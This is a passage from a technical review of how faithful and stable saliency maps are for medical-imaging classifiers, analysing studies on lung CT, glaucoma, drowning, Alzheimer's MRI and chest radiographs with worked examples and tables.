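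The chest CT scores also need caution because the team cropped each scan to a block centred on the nodule. A map that always marked the middle of the block would have been right every time. The slice transformer probably did not favour the middle slices, since the version used for the main results had no information about slice order. The encoder could have learned to favour the centre of each slice, but if it had relied on that alone, more than 28 of the 50 maps should have hit the core.

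The transformer's low score on knees probably has more to do with the target. With the same model design, saliency method and radiologist, the maps scored 26 hits on breast cancers and 28 on lung nodules but only 3 on torn menisci, even though they nearly always marked the right slice. A tear is a thin defect in a small piece of cartilage, much like the narrow chest findings on which Grad-CAM did badly. The classifier was also less accurate on knees, which may have contributed.

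Müller-Franzes and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are subjective and that a second radiologist would have made them more robust. Blinding may also have been incomplete, because the ResNet's maps were spread over many slices and the transformer's were not, so the radiologist could have learned to tell them apart.

*Seeing Isn't Always Believing* (Panboonyuen, 2026), a study of lung cancer on CT, provides much weaker evidence. Panboonyuen trained five networks to sort single slices into normal, benign and malignant, using 1,190 slices from 110 patients. Their accuracy ranged from 0.83 to 0.89. The paper defines a localization score as the share of the tumour that the Grad-CAM map covers, so a map that covered the whole image would score a perfect 1. It gives no values for this score in its results. Instead, Panboonyuen judged the maps by eye on ten slices, five of them malignant.

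The paper also contradicts itself about the vision transformer. According to the abstract, Grad-CAM highlights tumours well in most convolutional networks but is markedly less faithful on the transformer. In the discussion of the ten slices, the transformer's maps pinpoint the malignant regions, while the maps for ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 are diffuse and those for DenseNet-161 highlight the edges of the image. Panboonyuen suspects that DenseNet-161 uses a shortcut, but an unfaithful saliency method can also produce a badly placed map. Even if the two accounts agreed, ten slices would be too few to establish how faithful Grad-CAM is on the transformer.

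The networks' accuracy may also be inflated. The paper does not mention keeping each patient's slices together when splitting the data, so the test set may contain near-copies of training images. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of endoscopy images, guarded against this before scoring its maps by excluding 107 polyp images that closely resembled training or validation images.

### Glaucoma and the optic disc

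Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, and its signs on a retinal photograph appear at the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The hollow in the disc, called the cup, gets larger, and the rim around it gets thinner. Early on, the rim thins most in its lower and upper parts on the side nearest the temple (the temporal inferior and temporal superior sectors). Doctors combine the photograph with the patient's history and other tests to diagnose glaucoma, so there is no outlined lesion to score a saliency map against.

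Sigut and colleagues asked instead whether the maps mostly highlight the sectors that doctors examine. They trained 20 networks, five of each of four designs, using 739 photographs that two experts had annotated, with 148 held back for testing. They dropped two of the nine saliency methods because their maps changed too little when they retrained the networks on partly scrambled labels. For each remaining map, they kept the pixels above 75% of the maximum and measured the share in each of six sectors of the disc and in the background. They then counted how often each area had the largest share.

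The table gives these percentages for images that the networks classified as glaucoma, averaged over networks and methods. It leaves out two nasal sectors that rarely came first. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, and chance performance is 0.5. The table gives it for the best network of each design.

| Test images | Balanced accuracy | Temporal inferior | Temporal superior | Temporal | Nasal | Background |
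|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team's own | 0.93–0.97 | 17.2% | 10.3% | 23.1% | 15.9% | 16.6% |
| REFUGE | 0.85–0.89 | 14.4% | 7.1% | 21.9% | 17.8% | 23.9% |
| DRISHTI-GS1 | 0.79–0.85 | 12.9% | 10.5% | 26.4% | 22.1% | 14.6% |
| G1020 | 0.50–0.53 | 10.9% | 7.3% | 25.1% | 16.9% | 28.2% |

On Sigut and colleagues' own images, the temporal and temporal inferior sectors ranked highest, which roughly fits medical criteria, but the temporal superior sector ranked below the background, which does not. On the three outside datasets, the temporal inferior sector fell to fourth place, and the team concludes that the agreement with medical criteria had disappeared.

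That conclusion is too strong for REFUGE. The temporal inferior sector ranked first in 14.4% of the images classified as glaucoma and 6.4% of those classified as healthy, a larger ratio than on the team's own images (17.2% and 9.5%). Other areas ranked first more often, but the maps still distinguished the two groups in the expected sector. On G1020, the networks performed little better than chance. A faithful map of such a classifier need not follow medical criteria, so the G1020 results are not evidence against the saliency methods.

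The measure also does not correct for the size of each area. Bright pixels scattered at random would fall mostly in the largest area, so a high percentage for the background or a wide sector may only reflect its size. Still, some of the attention to the background may be justified. Sigut and colleagues cite experiments in which other researchers covered the optic disc and found that the surrounding retina may contain enough information to detect glaucoma.

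### Drowning on postmortem CT

No single sign on a CT scan proves that a person drowned. Fluid in the airways, fluid around the lungs and hazy patches in the lungs all count as evidence, and the patches are especially hard to outline. For *Inconsistency between Human Observation and Deep Learning Models* (2024), Zeng, Zhang and colleagues trained three networks on scans from 313 autopsy cases, 153 of them drownings. Four radiological technologists annotated 150 images from the 25 drowning cases in the test set. They worked from the autopsy and radiology reports and revised their outlines after comments from a more experienced supervisor, but the team kept the four versions separate.

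The saliency method was Score-CAM. Like Grad-CAM, it combines feature maps, but it weights each map using the classifier's score for the image masked by that map. The team first compared the whole highlighted area with the annotations, then only the part above an Otsu threshold. The table gives medians over the four annotators.

| Network | AUROC | Precision, whole map | Recall, whole map | IoU, whole map | IoU after Otsu threshold |
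|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| VGG16 | 0.97 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Inception-ResNet-V2 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

For the whole maps, the IoU falls as the AUROC rises. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the larger networks overfitted the small dataset, but the size of the maps is a simpler explanation. Recall divided by precision gives the area of the map relative to the annotation, which is about 1 for AlexNet, 2.4 for VGG16 and 7 for Inception-ResNet-V2. A map 7 times the size of the annotation can have an IoU of at most 0.14, which is Inception-ResNet-V2's score. Its map covered everything the annotators had marked, so the score mainly reflects the map's size.

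With the Otsu threshold, VGG16 moves into first place, and AlexNet's IoU drops from 0.48 to 0.19 because its map covers only a fifth of the annotated area. However, 80% of AlexNet's thresholded map lies on annotated tissue, which is the highest precision in the study. Someone who wanted a pointer to suspicious tissue might therefore prefer this map despite its lower IoU.

Individual maps also contained errors that no threshold would fix. In one drowning case that VGG16 classified correctly, most annotators had marked fluid around the lungs, but the map did not highlight it. In another that VGG16 missed, the map highlighted dry airways and not the fluid-filled ones. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the network responds to dry airways because their edges are sharp, whereas fluid resembles the surrounding tissue.

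The annotators disagreed too, with one marking significantly smaller areas than the other three. This lowered AlexNet's median IoU to 0.42 against that person's outlines, compared with 0.49 to 0.52 against the others'. The team compared the sizes of the four annotators' outlines but not how much they overlapped, so these scores have no human benchmark.

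## Stability under retraining, new architectures and altered images

A localization score describes the saliency maps of the particular trained networks that were tested. Suppliers retrain their classifiers on new data and sometimes change the architecture, and images vary with the scanner and its settings. If these changes alter the maps, the earlier score may no longer apply, and radiologists used to the old maps may misread the new ones.

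### Why equally accurate networks can give different maps

Training usually starts from random weights and goes through the images in random order, so two runs of the same program end with different weights. Many sets of weights can fit the training labels equally well, and the loss does not favour one over another. A classifier with two inputs is enough to show this. Let $x_1$ be 1 if a radiograph shows a pocket of air and 0 if it does not, let $x_2$ do the same for a chest tube, and let the class score for pneumothorax be

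$$z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b.$$

Suppose that every training patient with a pneumothorax has both features and every other patient has neither. Then $x_1 = x_2$ in every image, and the score depends only on the sum of the two weights. The derivatives of the total loss *L* with respect to the weights are also equal:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = \sum (p-y)\,x_1 = \sum (p-y)\,x_2 = \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2}.$$

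Gradient descent therefore moves both weights by the same amount, and the difference $w_1 - w_2$ keeps its random starting value. Suppose the difference is 4 in network A and −4 in network B, and training brings the sum to 6 and the bias to −3 in both. A ends with weights of 5 for the air and 1 for the tube, and B with 1 and 5. Both networks give patients with both features a probability of 95% and patients with neither feature 5%, so testing them on similar patients can't tell them apart. A gradient map is brighter over the air for A and over the tube for B, and both maps are correct. But for an untreated patient, who has the air but no tube, network A gives a probability of 88% and network B gives 12%.

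In this example, the maps show a difference between the networks that the AUROC does not. But a saliency method that magnifies small fluctuations in the derivative could also draw different maps for two networks that respond almost identically to any realistic change in the image, and then the method is at fault. To tell which explanation is right, researchers have to alter the image and compare the networks' scores. Here, removing the pocket of air lowers A's score by 5 and B's by only 1, which confirms that the networks differ. Most retraining studies compare only the maps, so they measure the stability of the network and the method together.

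### Retrained chest radiograph classifiers

Arun and colleagues measured the similarity of two maps with the structural similarity index (SSIM). It compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images within small windows. For windows *a* and *b* at the same position, the usual formula is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+c_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)},$$

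where $\mu$ is the mean of the pixel values, $\sigma^2$ is their variance and $\sigma_{ab}$ is the covariance of the two windows. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. Software averages the result over all windows, and identical images score 1.

To test repeatability, the team trained InceptionV3 twice on the same data and compared the two networks' maps for each test image. To test reproducibility, they compared maps from InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121. The networks classified about equally well. On pneumothorax, the AUROCs were 0.889 and 0.907 for the two InceptionV3 networks and 0.909 for DenseNet-121. On pneumonia, they were 0.936, 0.940 and 0.927.

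The table gives the results for XRAI and SmoothGrad, which had the highest and lowest repeatability on both findings. The last column comes from a different part of the study, which measured how similar maps of different images are by comparing 50 random pairs made with the same method on the same network.

| Finding and method | Same image, retrained network | Same image, other architecture | Different images, same network |
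|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, XRAI | 0.643 | 0.487 | 0.631 |
| Pneumothorax, SmoothGrad | 0.176 | above 0.176 | 0.314 |
| Pneumonia, XRAI | 0.836 | 0.754 | 0.646 |
| Pneumonia, SmoothGrad | 0.270 | 0.184 | 0.315 |

Plain gradients had the lowest reproducibility on pneumothorax, at 0.169. For comparison, the outputs of two separately trained U-Nets had an SSIM of 0.976 on pneumothorax, and those of two RetinaNets had an SSIM of 0.802 on pneumonia. Among the saliency method results, only XRAI's repeatability on pneumonia exceeded these benchmarks.

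Each repeatability score comes from a single pair of networks, so a third training run might have given a noticeably different score. The test may also have been easier than it would be with networks trained from scratch. The team replaced only the final layer of a network already trained on everyday photographs, so both runs started with mostly the same weights.

### What counts as a high SSIM

Arun and colleagues passed a method if its SSIM was above 0.5, which they describe as the midpoint between no structural similarity and identical structure. SSIM can also be negative, when one map is bright where the other is dark. The cut-off is a convention, not the threshold at which two maps would direct a radiologist to the same part of the image.

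The similarity between maps of different images is a more useful baseline. Only XRAI and Guided Grad-CAM passed the repeatability test on pneumothorax. But maps of different radiographs had an average SSIM of 0.631 with XRAI and 0.627 with Guided Grad-CAM, so both methods would have passed even if the team had compared the wrong images. XRAI's repeatability on pneumothorax was only 0.012 above this baseline. On pneumonia it was 0.190 above, so those maps kept some information about the individual image when the network changed.

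SmoothGrad fell below its baseline on both findings. Two networks' maps of the same radiograph were less alike than one network's maps of two different radiographs, so the network affected the map's appearance more than the image did. This could happen if each network produces maps with its own texture. Differences in scale could also contribute, because SSIM between unnormalized maps falls when one network's values are generally larger. The maps also kept the sign of each value, so two networks that both relied on a region could get a low SSIM if brightening it raised one network's output and lowered the other's.

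SSIM also gives higher scores to some kinds of map regardless of what they show. Suppose an image is divided into 100 windows, and one map is uniformly bright in four of them while another is uniformly bright in four different ones. The bright areas don't overlap, so their intersection over union is 0. But the 92 windows that are empty in both maps score 1 and the other eight score almost 0, so the average SSIM is 0.92. Speckled maps can instead score too low. If the specks in two maps are scattered independently over the same lung, the covariance and the SSIM are close to zero in every window there, although a radiologist would look at the same lung with either map.

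Blank areas in the U-Nets' outputs could explain part of their SSIM of 0.976. A U-Net trained to outline a pneumothorax should leave most of the radiograph blank, so two U-Nets would get a high score even if they disagreed about the outline. The study doesn't report the SSIM between U-Net outputs for different images, which would have shown how much of the 0.976 was due to agreement about the disease.

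XRAI's maps may be more stable because it divides an image into regions before scoring them. The region borders come from the radiograph, so they are the same for every network. Arun and colleagues suggest that merging small regions into larger ones also makes the maps more stable. Some of this stability has little to do with what the network learned, because XRAI's maps stay similar even when researchers replace the trained weights with random ones. Grad-CAM's maps are less stable because they come from a grid of 10 by 10 values in these networks, and enlarging the grid spreads a change in one value over a visible part of the image.

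The evidence from bone radiographs is no more favourable. In *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (2024), Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues repeat their 2022 abstract's conclusion that no method met all their criteria.

### Ten identical trainings on brain scans

Measuring how much maps vary between training runs requires more than two networks. In *Testing the robustness of attribution methods for convolutional neural networks*, Eitel and Ritter (2019) trained the same network ten times to distinguish patients with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people on MRI scans. The dataset had 969 scans of 344 people, 60 of whom were kept for testing. Each run used the same settings but different random starting weights and a different scan order. Balanced accuracy averaged 86.7% and ranged from 83.1% to 90.1%.

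They made maps with four methods: guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation, occlusion, and gradient × input, which multiplies each derivative by the image's brightness at that point. They then used a brain atlas to rank regions by relevance, the amount of attribution each received, and counted how many of the top ten regions each pair of training runs shared. The table gives the average overlap for three ways of ranking.

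| Method | Total relevance | Relevance divided by region size | Relevance in patients divided by relevance in healthy people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 72.6% | 69.0% | 46.4% |
| Guided backpropagation | 96.6% | 80.6% | 68.6% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 96.8% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Occlusion | 84.6% | 74.2% | 67.8% |

The 96.6% overlap in the first column overstates how stable guided backpropagation is, because total relevance favours large regions, such as the white matter and the cerebellum, which rank near the top in any case. When Eitel and Ritter averaged the method's maps over all correctly detected patients, the ten averages looked clearly different. Some highlighted the hippocampus, which shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, and others did not. Several gave a large share of the relevance to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain.

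Dividing a region's relevance by its size removes the advantage of larger regions, and dividing by the relevance in healthy people highlights what sets patients apart. Overlap between the rankings fell at each step for all four methods. The rankings were therefore least stable when used to show which regions the network uses as evidence of disease, which is what matters most to a neurologist. Some of this fall may come from the calculation, since a ratio becomes erratic when the relevance in healthy people is close to zero.

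The choice of measure also affects which method looks more stable. When Eitel and Ritter measured the distance between average maps voxel by voxel (a voxel is a three-dimensional pixel), occlusion scored about eight times worse than gradient × input, but occlusion is better in every column of the table. A voxel-by-voxel distance adds up differences over the whole map, so it tends to penalize broad patches, while the regional ranking mostly ignores how smooth a map is.

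Eitel and Ritter think the variation probably arose because each training run reached a different local minimum, a set of weights that no small adjustment would improve. They consider a method highly preferable if it still produces similar results. This preference is hard to reconcile with their explanation, because if the ten networks really did use different parts of the brain, a method that gave ten similar maps would conceal it. The preference makes sense for a researcher who wants to know which regions Alzheimer's disease affects, but not for a developer who wants to check one of the ten networks.

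### Testing the networks as well as the maps

Thibeau-Sutre, Colliot and colleagues (2019), in *Visualization approach to assess the robustness of neural networks*, went further and tested whether the retrained networks themselves behaved differently. They also studied Alzheimer's disease, using images that give the probability of grey matter at each voxel. Patients lose grey matter, so the team looked for the smallest and smoothest set of voxels where restoring it would make the network call a patient healthy. If *X*(*u*) is the value at voxel *u* and *m*(*u*) is a mask between 0 and 1, the altered image is

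$$X'(u) = m(u)\,X(u) + \big(1-m(u)\big).$$

The mask leaves a voxel unchanged where its value is 1 and replaces it with pure grey matter where its value is 0. An optimizer adjusts the mask to lower the network's probability of Alzheimer's disease while keeping the changed area of the image small. The finished mask serves as a saliency map, and the team could apply a mask made for one network to another. If both networks rely on the same regions, the second network's output should also change.

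The table compares pairs of masks in two ways. Regional similarity is 1 if both masks are spread over the brain's regions in the same proportions and 0 if they have no region in common. The remaining probability is the average probability of Alzheimer's disease after the team applied the other mask in the pair, so a value near 1 means this mask had almost no effect. Individual masks fit one scan, and group masks fit many patients at once.

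| Masks compared | Regional similarity | Remaining probability |
|---|---|---|
| Individual, same patient at different visits | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| Individual, different patients | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Group, same network, patients from two studies | 0.89 to 0.99 | below 0.001 |
| Group, network retrained on the same data | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Group, network retrained on a different split of the data | 0.65 | 0.78 |

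Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues emphasize that retraining changed the masks more than switching patients did (0.69 against 0.80). That comparison is not quite fair, because it compares group masks with individual ones, and the penalties on large or rough masks were 100 times stronger for the individual masks. The third and fourth rows make a better comparison, since both use group masks. A mask made for one network almost completely stopped that network from detecting disease in patients from another study, but a retrained network still gave patients an 82% probability of disease on average.

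This is good evidence that the networks differed, as A and B do in the two-input example. The networks for different splits had test accuracies between 0.86 and 0.90, so the difference was hardly visible in their accuracy. An optimizer might still have exploited a quirk of one network rather than the evidence that network normally uses, although the smoothness penalty and the success on a second group of patients make this less likely. The networks did share some regions, since the five that each mask covered most densely always included at least one hippocampus and the neighbouring parahippocampal gyrus. An expert who looked at only one of the masks would therefore be satisfied with it.

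### Stable averages and unstable single maps

Abrol, Fu and colleagues (2021) found more consistent results in a much larger experiment, described in *Deep learning encodes robust discriminative neuroimaging representations to outperform standard machine learning*. They trained a network 20 times to sort brain scans of 12,314 people into ten groups by age and sex, drawing new training and test sets each time. They calculated the relevance of each brain region from gradients and, separately, by covering one region at a time. For most regions, the average relevance stayed within a narrow range over the 20 runs. The regional averages from the two methods were also closely correlated (0.92).

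Averaging can produce this kind of stability even if single maps are erratic. Let $M_{is}$ be the relevance of the hippocampus in person *i*'s map after training run *s*, as a percentage of the total, and write it as

$$M_{is} = m + t_i + a_s + e_{is}.$$

Here *m* is the overall average, $t_i$ is person *i*'s own deviation from it, $a_s$ is a shift that the network from run *s* adds to everyone's map, and $e_{is}$ is noise that is independent between maps. Averaging over *n* people divides the standard deviation of the noise by $\sqrt{n}$. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points and the network's shift has one of 0.1. The difference between two runs' maps of the same person then has a standard deviation of 4.2 points. If each run's maps are averaged over the same 1,157 people (the size of Abrol's test sets), the difference between the two averages has a standard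 deviation of 0.2 points. Averaging over all the voxels in a region reduces noise in the same way.

Averaging over more people does not shrink the term $a_s$, so the average maps of Eitel and Ritter and the group masks of Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues could still differ between runs. Those teams trained on roughly 250 and 370 people, whereas Abrol and colleagues trained on 10,000. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues suggest that their network may have had too few samples to learn stable features. The studies also differ in other ways. Any two of Abrol's training sets had about 81% of their people in common, and signs of age and sex in healthy people may be easier to identify than signs of disease.

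Saliency maps can vary with the random start of training, so *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) scores image regions and correlates those scores between models instead of reading single maps. Two of its three correlation measures were highly stable when its networks, ResNet50 and InceptionV3, started from different random weights, and the third was slightly less so. A developer could therefore use regional averages to study what a classifier tends to rely on, but a clinician sees one patient's map, in which no noise has been averaged out.

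### Small changes to the image

Researchers who alter the image but keep the same network can rule out differences between networks as the reason saliency maps change. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* (2024), Zhang, Chao and colleagues tested seven saliency methods this way on 191,229 chest radiographs from CheXpert and 7,022 brain MRI images. A catalogue entry for the study, *Prediction–Saliency Correlation (PSC) for evaluating saliency methods in radiology AI* (2025), lists the networks as DenseNet-121 and ResNet-152.

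The alterations were adversarial, meaning that an algorithm searched for slight changes in pixel values that would affect the output in a particular way. Such changes can alter the prediction while leaving the map nearly the same, or the reverse. Either result is a failure, because users rely on the map to change when the prediction changes (sensitivity) and to stay the same when it does not (robustness).

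Zhang and colleagues used the prediction-saliency correlation to measure how closely changes in the saliency map follow changes in the prediction. It is close to 1 if the two change together and close to 0 if their changes are unrelated. On CheXpert, the best results were 0.25 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.38) for sensitivity and 0.12 (0.0 to 0.25) for robustness.

They also tested a research prototype from a commercial vendor without knowing how its model worked. The altered images reduced its AUROC by 8.6% without affecting the saliency map, so a radiologist could not have told from the map that the predictions had become less accurate.

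Radiologists could not reliably spot the alterations either. Two of them examined 270 pairs of radiographs and correctly identified the altered images less than 44.8% of the time. If the task was to choose one image from each pair, guessing would have been correct about 50% of the time.

Rescaling for display can make a saliency map look unchanged even when the gradients are not faulty. In a network that ends in averaging and a linear layer, the class activation map adds up to the evidence in the class score. If the evidence is 3 and the bias is −2, the score is 1 and the probability is 73%. An alteration that halves every feature map lowers the evidence to 1.5, the score to −0.5 and the probability to 38%. It also halves every value in the class activation map, but software that stretches each map to the full colour range draws the same picture. Displaying all maps on a fixed scale would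 reveal this change, though not one that rearranged the evidence.

The low correlations come from images chosen so that the prediction and the map would not change together. They show that this can happen without a visible change in the radiograph, but not how often ordinary differences in exposure, positioning or file compression would cause it. A hospital could investigate this by making several versions of its own radiographs with realistic changes and comparing the maps wherever the prediction stays nearly the same.

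### Different methods on the same network

The map depends on the saliency method, even when the network and image stay the same. In the glaucoma study, Sigut and colleagues correlated the maps that different methods produced for each of their 20 networks. The correlations were highest among methods that send gradients back to the pixels. Grad-CAM and occlusion had low correlations with the other methods and with each other. The pattern was similar for all four network designs.

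The low agreement between occlusion and gradient methods contrasts with the correlation of 0.92 that Abrol and colleagues found between them. Averaging probably explains this difference too. Abrol and colleagues compared averages for whole brain regions over many people, and two methods can agree on those averages while putting the bright spots in different places on an individual map.

In 2026, Chapagai and colleagues compared Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP by reducing each map to a single number, the share of its attribution that falls on the chest divided by the share of the image that the chest occupies. They then calculated rank correlations between the methods' scores. On DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM and SHAP agreed fairly well (0.657 to 0.792), while LIME agreed poorly with both (0.063 to 0.454). On the vision transformer, LIME and SHAP agreed with each other but not with Grad-CAM.

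These correlations are better evidence of disagreement than of agreement. If one map concentrates on the chest and another does not, the maps must differ. But a map of the left lung and a map of the right lung can have the same score, so even a correlation of 0.79 does not mean that two methods highlight the same place. A hospital could not settle disagreements by taking the majority view of the three methods, because that would reject LIME on one network and Grad-CAM on the other. Grad-CAM and the version of SHAP that Chapagai and colleagues used both depend on gradients, so their agreement on DenseNet-121 is not fully independent confirmation.

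Some of LIME's disagreement with other methods may be random error. LIME fits its linear model to a random sample of altered images, so running it twice on the same radiograph can give two different maps. This noise would lower its correlation with any other method. Using more altered images would reduce the noise but require more computation.

Correctly calculated saliency maps can also disagree. In the earlier example of a classifier that needs either a tube or a pocket of air, occlusion gives a blank map when both are present, while SHAP gives each half the score. A radiologist who sees only the coloured overlay cannot tell which method produced it.

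The settings of a single method can matter as much as the choice of method. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues varied the penalty that keeps their masks smooth, without changing the network or the patients. Neighbouring settings gave similar masks, but the regional similarity between masks from the two most extreme settings was 0.72, lower than the 0.80 between the masks of different patients. With another setting, the similarity fell to between 0.32 and 0.37 because one mask had spread thinly over the whole brain, although the highlighted regions looked much the same by eye. The team chose the final settings partly by visual inspection, which tends to favour masks that look plausible.

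## Whether a map shows what the model used

In the thought experiment by Saporta and colleagues, a badly placed map could mean that the classifier relied on a confounder, that the map misrepresented a sound classifier, or both. A well-placed map is also ambiguous, because the classifier may have used a shortcut that the map does not show.

A localization score compares the map with the patient's disease, not with what the classifier used. If the map and the disease don't match, the score can't show whether the map or the classifier is at fault. To find out, researchers need information about the classifier that doesn't come from the map. In separate tests, they have erased what the network learned, removed the highlighted parts of the image and rerun the network, and trained networks on a shortcut they planted themselves.

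### Replacing the learned weights with random ones

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that explains what a network learned should change when random numbers replace the weights. They took an Inception v3 network trained on everyday photographs and randomized its weights in 17 steps, from the layer that outputs the class scores down to the layer that reads the pixels. After each step, they recomputed the maps and compared them with the originals.

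Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights were randomized, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps hardly changed, even when every weight was random. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) likewise found that the methods that leave the gradients unmodified on the backward pass all respond to randomization. Guided backpropagation modifies the gradients by discarding the negative ones.

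Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. After Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks of the network, the map for a photograph of a bird still showed the bird's outline, and a person looking at the overlay would barely have noticed a change. The rank correlation between the old and new maps also stayed high when the researchers ignored the sign of each value. With the signs included, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

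The choice of measure therefore affects whether a method passes. Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM as passing and guided backpropagation as failing, but by SSIM the two methods' maps changed by similar amounts, and Grad-CAM's were among those that changed least.

In a second experiment, the team shuffled the training labels instead of randomizing the weights, then trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The network did no better than chance on new images. Because it had not learned how images relate to their true labels, its maps should differ from those of a properly trained network. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM again changed, but guided backpropagation still gave positive values to most of a handwritten digit.

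### How an untrained network can draw a convincing map

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no training. The two looked very similar, especially when the maps came from guided backpropagation. Using a one-layer network, the researchers traced part of the resemblance to the structure of convolutional networks.

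A one-dimensional example shows the effect. Each unit takes two neighbouring pixels and outputs $\max(0,\ w_1x_i + w_2x_{i+1})$, and the class score is the sum of these outputs. Six pixels from the middle of a longer row cross the edge of a rib, where the brightness rises from 1 to 3. The table gives the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel for two arbitrary pairs of weights.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
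|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient map, weights −2 and 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient map, weights 2 and −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The edge of the rib shows up in both maps, although nobody chose the weights to detect ribs. With weights of −2 and 1, only the unit that straddles the edge is active, and with weights of 2 and −1, only that unit is inactive. In a uniform area all the units have the same output, so the map is flat there. Some other weights would miss this edge, but a real network has many filters in each layer.

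Integrated Gradients maps resemble the image for a more direct reason, because with a black baseline the method multiplies each pixel's averaged gradient by its brightness. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by random numbers instead of gradients, the image's structure dominated the result. On a radiograph, the product would show bright bones and dark lungs whatever the network had learned.

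A saliency map that traces the edges in an image can still look right to an expert. Disease often has edges, so the map will include the border of a mass or a collapsed lung. A radiologist who expects the classifier to have detected the disease may take the map as proof that it did.

### Random weights on chest radiographs

Arun and colleagues ran the randomization test on their InceptionV3 classifiers for pneumothorax and pneumonia. With every layer randomized, both classifiers had an AUROC of 0.5. A method passed if the similarity (SSIM) between the trained and randomized networks' maps of the same patient was below the threshold in the table. That threshold is the average SSIM between the trained network's maps of different patients, calculated over 50 pairs.

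| Method | Pneumothorax, random weights | Pneumothorax, threshold | Pneumonia, random weights | Pneumonia, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.250 (fails) | 0.239 | 0.173 | 0.200 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.565 (fails) | 0.314 | 0.253 | 0.315 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.306 (fails) | 0.239 | 0.230 (fails) | 0.212 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 0.567 (fails) | 0.501 | 0.324 | 0.600 |
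| Grad-CAM | 0.430 | 0.435 | 0.369 | 0.542 |
| XRAI | 0.814 (fails) | 0.631 | 0.723 (fails) | 0.646 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.355 | 0.359 | 0.234 | 0.299 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.409 | 0.627 | 0.494 | 0.564 |

Five of the eight methods fail on pneumothorax and two fail on pneumonia, but several results are too close to rely on. On pneumothorax, Grad-CAM passes by 0.005 and guided backpropagation by 0.004, while plain gradients fail by 0.011. The SSIM of Grad-CAM maps had a standard deviation of about 0.1 across pairs, so an average over 50 pairs has a standard error of about 0.015. That is larger than Grad-CAM's margin, so a different set of 50 pairs could have reversed its result.

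These results also disagree with the earlier ones. Guided backpropagation fails in the experiments of Adebayo and colleagues but passes here, while plain gradients pass there and fail here on pneumothorax. Arun and colleagues report that the SSIM for guided backpropagation stayed above the threshold until they reached the last layer to be randomized, the one nearest the pixels. They also cite a theoretical study by Nie and colleagues, which found that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the image regardless of what the network decides. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence for the method.

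XRAI clearly failed on both findings, even though it localized disease best and had the most repeatable maps. On pneumothorax, the untrained network's maps resembled the original maps more closely (0.814) than did those of a second, properly trained network (0.643).

A simple model explains how a map can be this stable without depending much on training. Write the map as

$$M = S + N,$$

where *S* is the part that any network would produce from this radiograph and *N* is a part specific to one network. If the *N* parts of two networks are independent and equally variable, the correlation between their maps is

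$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_S^2}{\sigma_S^2+\sigma_N^2}.$$

With $\sigma_S^2 = 4$ and $\sigma_N^2 = 1$, the correlation between the maps of any two networks is 0.8, whether or not the networks are trained. XRAI has a large $S$ because its region borders come from the radiograph.

One can find out how much of the stability comes from learning by subtracting the similarity between maps from a trained and an untrained network from the similarity between maps from two trained networks. For XRAI, the difference is 0.643 − 0.814 = −0.171 on pneumothorax and 0.836 − 0.723 = 0.113 on pneumonia. Only the pneumonia result is a sign that two trained networks share something an untrained one lacks.

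The trained network's XRAI maps located both findings better than the untrained network's, so they contain some information from training. SSIM can miss a change in which region ranks highest because it averages over the whole image, while a localization score depends heavily on that region.

### Objections to the randomization test

Yona and Greenfeld argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that the result of a sanity check depends on the images as well as the method. If a photograph shows one object on a plain background, a trained network should use the object. An untrained network's map will also highlight the object because all the edges are there, so the two maps look alike even though the trained network's map is correct.

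To separate these possibilities, they built images with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the shape. The maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from an untrained network's maps. They saw no reason to prefer plain or guided backpropagation based on this kind of test, since both passed. Chest radiographs fall between the two designs because they contain many structures besides the disease, but the ribs, heart and diaphragm produce strong edges in every patient.

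Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* that a useless map can pass a randomization check. A program that ignored the network and drew new random dots each time would get an almost perfect result, because its maps would never resemble each other. Passing is therefore a minimum requirement and does not show that a method is faithful.

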